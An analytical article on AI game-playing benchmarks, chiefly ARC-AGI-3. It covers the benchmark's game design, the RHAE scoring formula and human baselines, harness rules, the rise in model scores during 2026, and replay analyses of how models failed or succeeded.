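lmgame-Bench did find signs of recall. In Ace Attorney, models whose output resembled fans' transcripts of the game also scored higher. The researchers then disguised names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. The link with the transcripts disappeared, and the ranking now followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning. They considered contamination negligible in Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, because these games have far too many possible positions to memorise. That rules out memorising moves, but not advice. Players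 have long recommended keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048, and a model can apply that to a position it has never seen.

Epoch AI tested models on Earthborne Rangers, which it chose partly because the game is obscure, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The models got the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last 20% of the games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved very little and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. They also tried few kinds of deck, although they could experiment in most of their games without affecting their score.

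The expert figure comes from one experienced player, and Epoch AI guesses that the models start out better than many beginners. But they lacked the improvement a person would presumably make over 30 games. A benchmark that averages a single score from each of many different games wouldn't reveal this. A strategy guide from an experienced player added 2 to 3.5 points, and Epoch AI later reported a larger gain from a guide with step-by-step instructions. The models were evidently better at using good advice than at working it out for themselves.

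## How ARC-AGI-3 is built and scored

The ARC Prize Foundation's studio made 135 new puzzle games for ARC-AGI-3, because a model can do well on famous games if its training data describes them. The score depends on how many actions a player needs to get through a game they have never seen. This is meant to show how quickly the player learned the game, which an average score doesn't show.

### What the player sees

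The player looks at a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. ARC Prize's documentation lists seven kinds of action, plus a reset. Four roughly mean up, down, left and right. A fifth does something different in each game, such as rotating an object or attaching it to another. The other two are clicking on a cell and undo. Each game uses only some of these actions and shows the player which ones, but not which cells respond to a click.

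Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A model learns from the standing instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to send its answer. In a toy example from ARC Prize's guide to writing new games, coloured blocks appear on the grid, and the player wins by clicking on all of them. A newcomer would have to click on a block, see it vanish, and guess that the aim is to clear the grid. The studio requires several mechanics per game and doesn't accept a single mechanic that just gets bigger from level to level, so it would presumably have rejected this game as too simple.

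The real games each have at least six levels. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which tests a harness on them. The first level of each game is an easy, wordless tutorial on the controls. Later levels combine things the player has already discovered, so someone who got through an early level by luck should get stuck. The later levels also take longer. In the game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth.

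According to the foundation, a player must be able to explore, work out how things behave, decide what the goal probably is, and plan how to reach it.

### Checking that the games are new

The studio's ban on cultural symbols covers both pictures of keys or flowers and conventions such as green for "go". The studio also gave each game a four-character code and keeps the longer working titles secret, because a title could hint at the solution.

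New games also had to differ from those the studio had already made. As a practical check, *ARC-AGI-3* compares the programs that solve two games. If a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined, the games are probably too alike. For example, if each game takes a 200-line program, the pair fails the check only if one program of 200 lines or fewer solves both.

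This test is lenient. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either of them. So if the separate programs are as short as possible, a pair fails only when one game's solution also solves the other with nothing added. Two games could share half their logic and still pass. The test also compares ARC-AGI-3 games only with each other, so the designers apparently had to use their own judgement to keep the games from resembling existing video games.

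The studio also wanted to rule out winning by luck, which had been a problem in a preview competition in summer 2025. The two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance. StochasticGoose, the winner, used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

For the full benchmark, the studio had software play each game at random for up to a million steps, and required that it never beat a level after the tutorial. Other software mapped each level as a network of positions connected by actions, then estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of once in 10,000 tries. Random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries, but the studio accepts some luck in tutorials.

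These checks rule out blind luck but not a systematic search, in which a program remembers every position it has reached and keeps trying new ones. The score is the defence against that, because searching takes many actions.

### Public and private games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The semi-private games are for testing commercial models. ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some may leak over time. The fully private games are for the ARC Prize competition, and very few partners have access to them.

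ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. The foundation believes that companies' models had trained, deliberately or not, on so many tasks like those in the earlier tests that keeping the exact test tasks secret was no longer enough. So it also gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. Someone who practises on the public games will learn the format and style, but should find few of the same puzzles in the private sets.

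ARC Prize contradicts itself about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, for both people and AI. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and says models should be expected to score higher on the semi-private set. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol fit the paper better, since OpenAI reports an official score of 7.8% and a score of 13.3% on the public games.

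The foundation uses the gap between the two scores to look for overfitting. If a model does better on the public games, it may have been trained on them, or they may be easier. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how hard both sets are for people, and the foundation has published game-by-game human results only for the public set.

### The human testers

The foundation compares models with members of the public, whom it invited to a testing centre in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's announcement of the human data, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458.) The participants came from various professions, and the foundation didn't select them for any particular skill. Each person had 90 minutes and tried about nine games on average, once each. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes,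 and they had to stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

At least ten people tried each game. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them independently finished every level. If fewer than two did, the developer watched the replays to see where people got stuck, then revised the game.

Testers received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each game they finished. Some responded by rushing through the games and abandoning the difficult ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions from the analysis. It also counted only attempts of more than 30 actions. Both decisions are reasonable, but they probably make people look slightly better.

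The payments also rewarded people for finishing games, not for using few actions. With a limited session and $5 for each success, it made sense to try something and see what happened instead of thinking for five minutes about the next move. The human action counts are therefore probably higher than the same people could have managed if they had been trying to use few actions. A model can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score.

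### How the score works

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It counts the actions a player takes when first playing a game, including those used to learn how the game works. It measures what Chollet calls skill-acquisition efficiency, but only narrowly, because it ignores time, computing power and cost. Tracking actions level by level comes from research on human game-playing in Josh Tenenbaum's lab, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

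Each level has a human baseline. The foundation ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most, and takes the middle person's count. If two people share the middle, it takes the slower one, so with four finishers the baseline comes from third place. A level's score depends on the baseline *h* and the model's own number of actions *a*:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

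A model that matches the baseline scores 1 on the level, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0, and the model can't go on to the next one.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the model finishes the first *k*, it is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1S_1+2S_2+\dots+nS_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

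The first term is a ceiling that stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The final score is the average over all games.

For example, suppose a game has five levels and a model finishes four of them.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 0.56 | 2 | 1.125 |
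| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.875. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 25.8%, well below the 66.7% maximum for completing four of five levels. So a model can finish most of a game, never use more than twice as many actions as the baseline, and still score only about 25%.

The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the 1.15 limit. Its text says a level can score at most 115%, but its equation applies the limit to the ratio *h*/*a* before squaring, which would allow 132%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness that used the official scoring program, applies the limit after squaring, as in the version shown above. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level.

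The difference matters mainly for very good players. Suppose a model easily beats the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game. On the last level, it could take about 20% more actions than the baseline and still score 100% for the game. Under the equation in the paper, it could take 68% more. A perfect score therefore doesn't quite mean that the model at least matched the median human on every level, contrary to ARC Prize's claim.

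### Why the average tester scores about half

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each game. They were usually not the same two people from game to game, and nobody had to finish every game. The 100% figure is therefore compatible with OpenAI's estimate, based on the published gameplay logs, that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

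People solved every level in fewer than half of the plays of the public games listed in ARC Prize's table (145 of 342, or 42%). All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Many of those who didn't finish a game came close, which still earns points. In bp35, for example, four people completed eight of the nine levels, which is worth up to 80%. People who complete a level still lose points if they are slower than the baseline, and by definition up to about half of them are.

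OpenAI gives no further details of its calculation, but the result is plausible. The forum user momom2 independently estimated an average of 40% to 80% from the graphs in the foundation's paper, with some help from Claude (*momom2's shortform*).

So a model that scores 48% on the public games does about as well as an ordinary tester, and one that scores 100% does much better. To score 100%, a person would have to finish all 25 games and, on most levels, be at least as efficient as the median of those who got that far. The foundation treats 100% as human-level, which makes sense for what people can do collectively, but very few individuals, if any, could reach it.

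### Disputes about the score

The squared ratio is the most disputed part of the formula. momom2 argues that it punishes below-human play for no good reason and is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches the best humans. The foundation replies in *ARC-AGI-3* that without squaring, a model taking twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, so the score would barely distinguish near-human play from much worse play. The foundation also wants to discourage models from trying things at random until something works.

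momom2 exaggerates, since a model that takes 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%. But low scores are indeed hard to interpret. In a five-level game, a model that finishes every level with four times the baseline number of actions scores 6.3%. A model that matches the baseline on the tutorial and then gets completely stuck scores 6.7%. The first model has worked out the whole game and the second has barely started, yet the second scores higher. The foundation modelled the score on a robotics measure called Success weighted by Path Length, but that measure doesn't square the ratio. Reporting the number of levels completed next to RHAE would mostly solve the problem.

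The human baseline has also been controversial, partly because the foundation changed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and beating it earned no extra credit. The foundation had excluded the best player to avoid outliers. On April 14 it switched the baseline to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 1.0 to 1.15, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

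ARC Prize gives two good reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best action count. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't score 100%. ARC Prize says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, which seems too low for people. Someone who took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player used to get 44% for a level, but would now get 100% if they were the median player.

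The new baseline is still noisy on the last levels of the hardest games, where it matters most, because it uses only the people who completed the level, and few do. Two of 12 testers finished sp80, so the baseline for its final level is apparently the slower of two people's counts. That level carries 6/21 of the game's score, or 29%. momom2 also points out that the baseline is close to the fewest possible actions in some games and far above it in others, so a model can waste many more actions in one game than in another for the same score. Testing more people on the hard games would help, although averaging over 55 games already evens out some of the noise.

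Another objection concerns the limit on actions. In the original test, the foundation stopped a model that used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It says it did so because a full test of a frontier model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished at that point would earn only 4%. That is right for the level itself, but a model that runs out of actions on level 2 also loses its chance at all the later levels, which count for most of the score. A model that was slow to understand the controls and then played well would lose a lot. Such cases may be rare, but the foundation gives no figures.

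People and models receive the games in different forms. People see coloured shapes on a screen. According to OpenAI, models in the official test receive only a text version of each frame, made up of 4,096 cell values. ARC Prize says that people and AI got identical information, because both had the same instructions and knew which actions were available. The content is the same, but a person can see at a glance that twelve red cells form an L, while a model has to work it out from rows of numbers.

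The foundation replies that perception isn't what holds models back. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which scored nearly perfectly on a variant of one public game using the Duke University harness, with the same interface. But that harness let the model write Python code to search and transform the record of earlier frames. The result shows that a model with the right tools can extract enough information from the text to win, but not that a model without them reads the grid as easily as a person sees it. A better test would give the same model pictures and text in turn, with no other changes, or ask some human testers to play from the numbers.

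### Overfitting and the rule against harnesses

The foundation tries to keep both task-specific and domain-specific overfitting from inflating scores. To show how easily someone can prepare a system for games they have already seen, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves. It doesn't consider scores on the public games a valid measure of progress and never reports them on its official leaderboard.

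Keeping games private is a weaker defence against domain-specific overfitting, which is preparation for this style of game in general. The foundation defines it broadly enough to include even choosing a harness's tools with ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

For this reason, the original official leaderboard allowed no harness beyond the bare loop that sends the frames and receives the actions. Every model got the same short instructions and no tools. It could leave notes for itself, because its whole reply carried over to the next turn. A company could still give its model tools on its own servers, where the foundation couldn't see them. People who wanted to use a harness could post their own results on a separate page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where entries have since reached 100% on the public games. (The foundation has since relaxed the official rule and now reports results with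 two kinds of harness.)

According to The Decoder, Chollet defended the original rule by pointing out that ordinary people need no special instructions or tools to play these games. He thinks a truly general AI shouldn't need them either. The foundation had also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. With the same model, the harnesses worked extremely well on some games and not at all on others.

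momom2 compares the rule to banning step-by-step reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, and expects models to do well as soon as they learn to build their own harnesses. The comparison is fair for general aids such as a better memory, which would be useful in almost any long task. It is much less convincing for a harness containing strategies for grid puzzles, because the author has then done part of the work that the test is supposed to measure. The experiment with the hired researchers shows that their harnesses didn't work for every game, but it doesn't show that every harness has the same problem.

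The rule also did not address training on lookalike games, which requires no harness. ARC Prize now generally tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, because it expects paying customers to push a company to make its models generally useful. A large company could meet that condition and still train for the test.

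## How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose, and what the replays show

When ARC Prize first tried its new games, simple search programs completed more levels than language models did. In July 2025 the foundation released three games as a preview and ran a 30-day competition on three others that the entrants had never seen. It ranked entries by levels completed and used action count only to break ties. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) also reports an efficiency score for each entry, an early form of RHAE.

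| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns during play | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search guided by rules and a small network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

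StochasticGoose started each game with almost no prior knowledge. In vc33, one of the public games, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect, then learned which parts of the picture responded and clicked mostly on those.

Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only five levels but had the second-best efficiency score, presumably because it used about 2,400 actions per completed level, compared with StochasticGoose's 14,000. It also ran on GPT-4.1, which was no longer one of OpenAI's strongest models. The preview therefore shows that search got further when extra actions carried little penalty, but not that it was better than language models at learning a game.

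### How search wins without understanding

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the graph search divides each picture into patches of a single colour, so that it can choose among a few objects instead of 4,096 cells. The program also masks the bar that counts down the remaining steps, because otherwise every picture would look new. It records each distinct picture as a point on a map, and each action as an arrow from one point to another.

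The program then tries actions it hasn't yet tested in its current position, starting with objects that look like buttons. When none are left, it follows the shortest known route to a position that still has untested actions. It doesn't need to understand the game to do this. If a level has 1,000 positions with four possible actions in each, there are only 4,000 moves to test, and one of them must win if the level can be won, though a person who understands the level might need just 20 moves.

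Search was also better than random play, and not just because it could take more actions. When Rudakov and colleagues limited every method to 4,000 actions per game, graph search completed ten levels of the three private games. Random play completed six and Fluxonian five. In full eight-hour runs, graph search completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in all six games. (A bug had kept it to 12 private levels in the official test, where it should have reached about 16.)

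The method fails when there are too many positions. In ls20, the player carries a key through a map and changes the key to match a door. The first level involves only the key's shape. The third adds its colour, which gives a person just one more rule to learn, but if there are four shapes and four colours, the program has to explore the same map up to 16 times. Graph search couldn't get past the second level.

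Dries Smit built StochasticGoose, the winning program. A description of a podcast interview with him, reposted on the site VoiceRank, calls the program brute force and says it collapsed once ARC Prize began scoring action efficiency.

### Six months of scores

ARC Prize launched the full benchmark in March 2026. Every frontier model scored below 1% at the time, The Decoder reported. The scores that follow are for the 55 semi-private games and come from the minimal harness that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves.

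| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

(The figure for Opus 4.6 is from the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, after the foundation changed the human baseline.)

The lowest scores in this range represent very little success. Completing only the tutorial of a six-level game earns at most 4.8% for that game. GPT-5.5 could have reached 0.43% by clearing five tutorials as efficiently as the median human and scoring zero on the other 50 games. ARC Prize also bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 0.43% and 0.50% is not meaningful.

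In July, Alberto's blog post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the new model 20 times better than its predecessor. That is roughly how much the score rose (from 0.43 to 7.8, or about 18 times), but it overstates the change in ability. Because of the extra weight on later levels and the squared ratio, a modest improvement in play can raise the score a lot. Alberto also extended the trend to predict that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, which turned out to be a good forecast. But his claim that people reliably score above 90% is wrong for individuals, given OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

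Some of the rise comes from changes in how ARC Prize ran the test. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation changed its standing instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. This could matter a lot, because a model that doesn't realise it can leave itself notes has to start again on every turn. GPT-5.5's score predates the change.

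The runs also had different budgets. The Opus 4.8 run cost more than ARC Prize's limit of $10,000, and the foundation said it would introduce a strict maximum per game. Astra's run, which scored 62.7%, cost $26,098. If the limit cut some earlier runs short, Astra's larger budget explains part of its lead, though probably only a small part.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks before answering, makes a larger difference. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 54.8% at high effort and 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5 was run only at high effort because the testing window was short. The two companies' settings may not mean the same thing, but 54.8% is probably the fairer figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%.

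Opus 5's jump may be less sudden than it looks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives ARC Prize's estimate that Anthropic's Fable-class models score around 20%. ARC Prize's list of results has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, which came out in June, a month before GPT-5.6 Sol set an official record of 7.8%. If the estimate applies to Fable 5, Anthropic's models were already well ahead of that record before Opus 5.

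None of these details can explain a rise from about 0.5% to over 60% in half a year. The models went from clearing a few tutorials to finishing many of the games, which is a large change in what they could do.

### The scores of autumn 2026

Several more models then scored close to 100%, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Listed date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
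| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

These scores can't simply be added to the earlier series, because ARC Prize now tests with two harnesses and the list has one score per model and no column for the harness. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features built by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarise long histories.

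The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 must be the Provider Adapter result, because Astra never scored above 62.7% with the Standard harness. ARC Prize may therefore be listing each model's best score from either harness. Most of the other scores above 96% probably also come from the Provider Adapter, but the list doesn't confirm this for any of them. Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% is the hardest to interpret, because it beats Astra's record if it comes from the Standard harness but is well behind Astra's score if it comes from the Provider Adapter.

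The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, mixed the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The right figure to compare with Sol's is Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. The autumn scores still show that at least three companies had models that could finish nearly all the games under some official condition. Many smaller models tested in the same months scored below 10%.

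### The competition for small models

The 2026 ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, is a separate test. Its entries play the fully private games and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, run under strict limits on computing power. The competition offers $700,000 of its $850,000 in prizes for a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

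ARC Prize (2026) announced the winners of a first round that ended on June 30. All three used open models small enough to run locally. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, took first place after replacing its small network with a language model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Its new entry, The Duck, represents the game as Python variables and lets the model write and run code. The second- and third-place entries showed pictures of the game to Google's Gemma-4-31B and asked it for the next action.

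Adding components around the model helped these teams less than one might expect. Tufa Labs reported that its hand-built tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from using images as well as text. The third-place entry could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but its best run had all of this switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games predicted the official ranking poorly.

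ARC Prize gave no scores in its announcement, so it's hard to say how far these small models trailed the commercial ones. A second round closed on September 30, and the competition's final results don't appear to be out yet.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

ARC Prize's replays record every action and any reasoning the model writes. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these replays from the public games. ARC Prize wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, but the replays show that both models noticed a good deal.

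The most common problem was that a model saw what an action did but never worked out how the game used it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew which action turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another action pour the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan and scored 0%.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took ls20, the game with the key, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It scored 0% there too. Other games reminded the models of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. ARC Prize doesn't object to using general ideas from earlier games, but a small visual likeness often led the models to assume a whole set of rules. They wasted actions testing those rules, so recall made their play worse. The Breakout mistake also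 suggests that GPT-5.5 hadn't learned ls20 itself, even though a version of the game had been public since July 2025.

In other games, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 had decided to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. As with Claude's notes in Mt. Moon, a false belief persisted after it had once seemed to work.

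ARC Prize concludes that Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on theories that were often wrong, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In ar25, however, where movements are mirrored, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirror almost at once and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also mentioned a mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris and Tower of Hanoi.

That comparison needs some caution. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompted it to describe how it understood the game. A model asked to interpret an unfamiliar picture may well list more games that the picture resembles. The written reasoning also may not have determined the model's actions.

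Some of the failures may also be due to lost memory. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official test. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once its harness kept its earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than Opus 4.7, so its success doesn't explain the earlier failures. But a player that loses its reasoning after each action will find it harder to combine what it saw at step 4 with what it saw at step 6, as Opus 4.7 needed to do in cd82.

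### Equations and shorthand

The later replays contain much more exact descriptions of the games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. A reflection equation is simple. If a mirror stands at column *m*, an object at column *x* has its image at

$$x' = 2m - x$$

With the mirror at column 30, an object at column 22 appears at column 38. A player who has the equation can calculate where to put the object before moving it, while one who knows only that "there is a mirror" still has to try different moves.

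Astra's notes were even more compact. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra recorded the position of each control, then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, wa30, it noted the turn, the character's coordinates, which way the character was facing, and whether the character was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

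Such notes connect what each control does with the order in which to use the controls, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. They also suit the Standard harness, where a model can keep only what it writes down, because short, exact notes save it from working out the same rule again.

ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Opus 4.7 had failed at the game ka59 because it carried a wrong rule into the next level, and checking predictions is a good way to catch such a rule. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

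ARC Prize examined the earlier models' failures systematically, but it chose these later examples as highlights. They show that Opus 5 and Astra could describe a game's rules in a form they could calculate with, but not how often the models did this or whether it caused their higher scores.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. It was therefore usually more efficient than a typical tester who completed the level. ARC Prize considers this a significant milestone because it had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI, even in games that an AI could finish.

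This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra learned the games in half as many actions. In its preview report, ARC Prize distinguished actions spent exploring from actions spent carrying out a plan. A person who has understood a maze may still take a wrong turn or a longer route than necessary. Astra could explore just as much as a person and use fewer actions overall by calculating a shorter route. The testers' pay also gave them little reason to save actions.

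Subtracting the length of the shortest known solution from both action counts would give a better idea of who learned faster. If the shortest known solution takes 20 actions, and a person uses 40 while Astra uses 25, the person took 20 extra actions and Astra took five. Extra actions include mistakes as well as exploration, but they exclude the moves that any player has to make.

ARC Prize also noticed that frontier models show a "more binary-like pattern" than it had expected. A model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works, and tends to fail if it doesn't. ARC Prize saw fewer cases than expected of a model understanding a game but taking many more actions than people do. Brute-force programs still win games with this kind of inefficient play.

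Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, and played four of them at or above the human level. Its 30.2% on the semi-private games therefore probably reflects good play in some games and little progress in others. A model could get a similar score (25%) with much more even play, by finishing every game in twice the baseline number of actions.

The pattern may look sharper than it is because the original limit on actions would have turned some slow successes into failures. Efficient play also doesn't always mean understanding, as Opus 4.7 showed in the first level of ka59. Winning several levels in a row as new rules appear is much better evidence of understanding.

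### What ARC Prize makes of saturation

The foundation said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a model was AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, but it calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what frontier models can do. It thinks Astra has met the benchmark's central challenge of working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reaching a goal without specific instructions.

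ARC Prize also points out how limited that environment is. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result, and each has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Most jobs offer less certainty. A customer may react differently to the same email on different days, and a business problem may have no solution.

In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the foundation had stressed the similarities instead, arguing that ARC-AGI-3 makes the same demands as real-world tasks and that agents facing unfamiliar websites and internal tools would often fail in exactly the same ways. Both positions make sense if learning such games is necessary for unfamiliar work but not sufficient. In that case, the early failures were a good reason to doubt that the models could do such work, and the later successes remove that reason but don't show that they can.

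ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems improving themselves. But it hasn't given up on the Standard harness, because it still expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 while carrying forward only its own notes. Astra's best score under that condition was 62.7%.

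## What a different harness does to the ARC-AGI-3 score

Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same 55 semi-private games. Comparisons like this are the closest thing to controlled experiments on game-playing models, because the games and scoring stay fixed while the software around the model changes. But they are rarely clean, because most researchers changed several parts of the harness at once, and most used the 25 public games, which anyone can study in advance.

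### The Duke harness on two new games

The earliest comparison, reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, used a harness from Duke University. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. The researchers had built the harness around three other public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), without access to the rest of the public set.

The tr87 result couldn't show whether models can read the grids unaided, because the harness let Opus 4.6 examine the frames with code. Astra's later runs are better evidence, because it finished nearly every game under ARC Prize's testing policy, which gives models no code execution unless the published settings state otherwise. A strong enough model can therefore manage without running code, though Opus 4.6 may not have been able to.

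The Duke researchers' harness worked on tr87, a game they hadn't seen, but failed on another new game. These results only partly support the foundation's conclusion that success on the games a harness was built around doesn't carry over to games its builders haven't seen.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on bp35, so it almost certainly never got past the tutorial. Completing only the first of the game's nine levels as efficiently as the median person would have earned 2.2%. The harness let the model treat past frames as data and search them with code. That was apparently all the model lacked in tr87, but in bp35 it still had to find out something that the harness didn't help it find. The foundation chose these two games to illustrate the extremes, so they don't show how often the harness helped.

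### How a model loses what it has worked out

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol involved much less outside help. With the official harness, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting adds advice about games.

In the official harness, the model reasons privately before each move, and the harness then discards that reasoning. Suppose that at turn 10 the model works out that a switch opens a gate, and plans to press the switch, walk around a wall and push a block through the gate. It replies with the first move and perhaps a short remark. At turn 11 it sees the new frame, its past moves and its remarks, but not its plan. It has to work out again what the switch does and why it pressed it, and may come up with a different plan. This happens after every move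 because the harness executes only one action per reply.

The harness also limits the history to 175,000 characters and deletes the oldest messages once the history exceeds that limit. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. Fewer moves fit when some of them produce several frames of animation. By the fiftieth move, the history no longer shows how the model learned the controls in the tutorial, although the later levels build on those lessons. A remark the model wrote at turn 5 is also gone, unless the model has kept copying it into newer replies.

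The model therefore loses its conclusions immediately and the evidence for them a little later. While it still has the evidence, it could reach the same conclusions again by thinking more. Once the evidence is gone too, it has to experiment again, and every experiment uses up actions.

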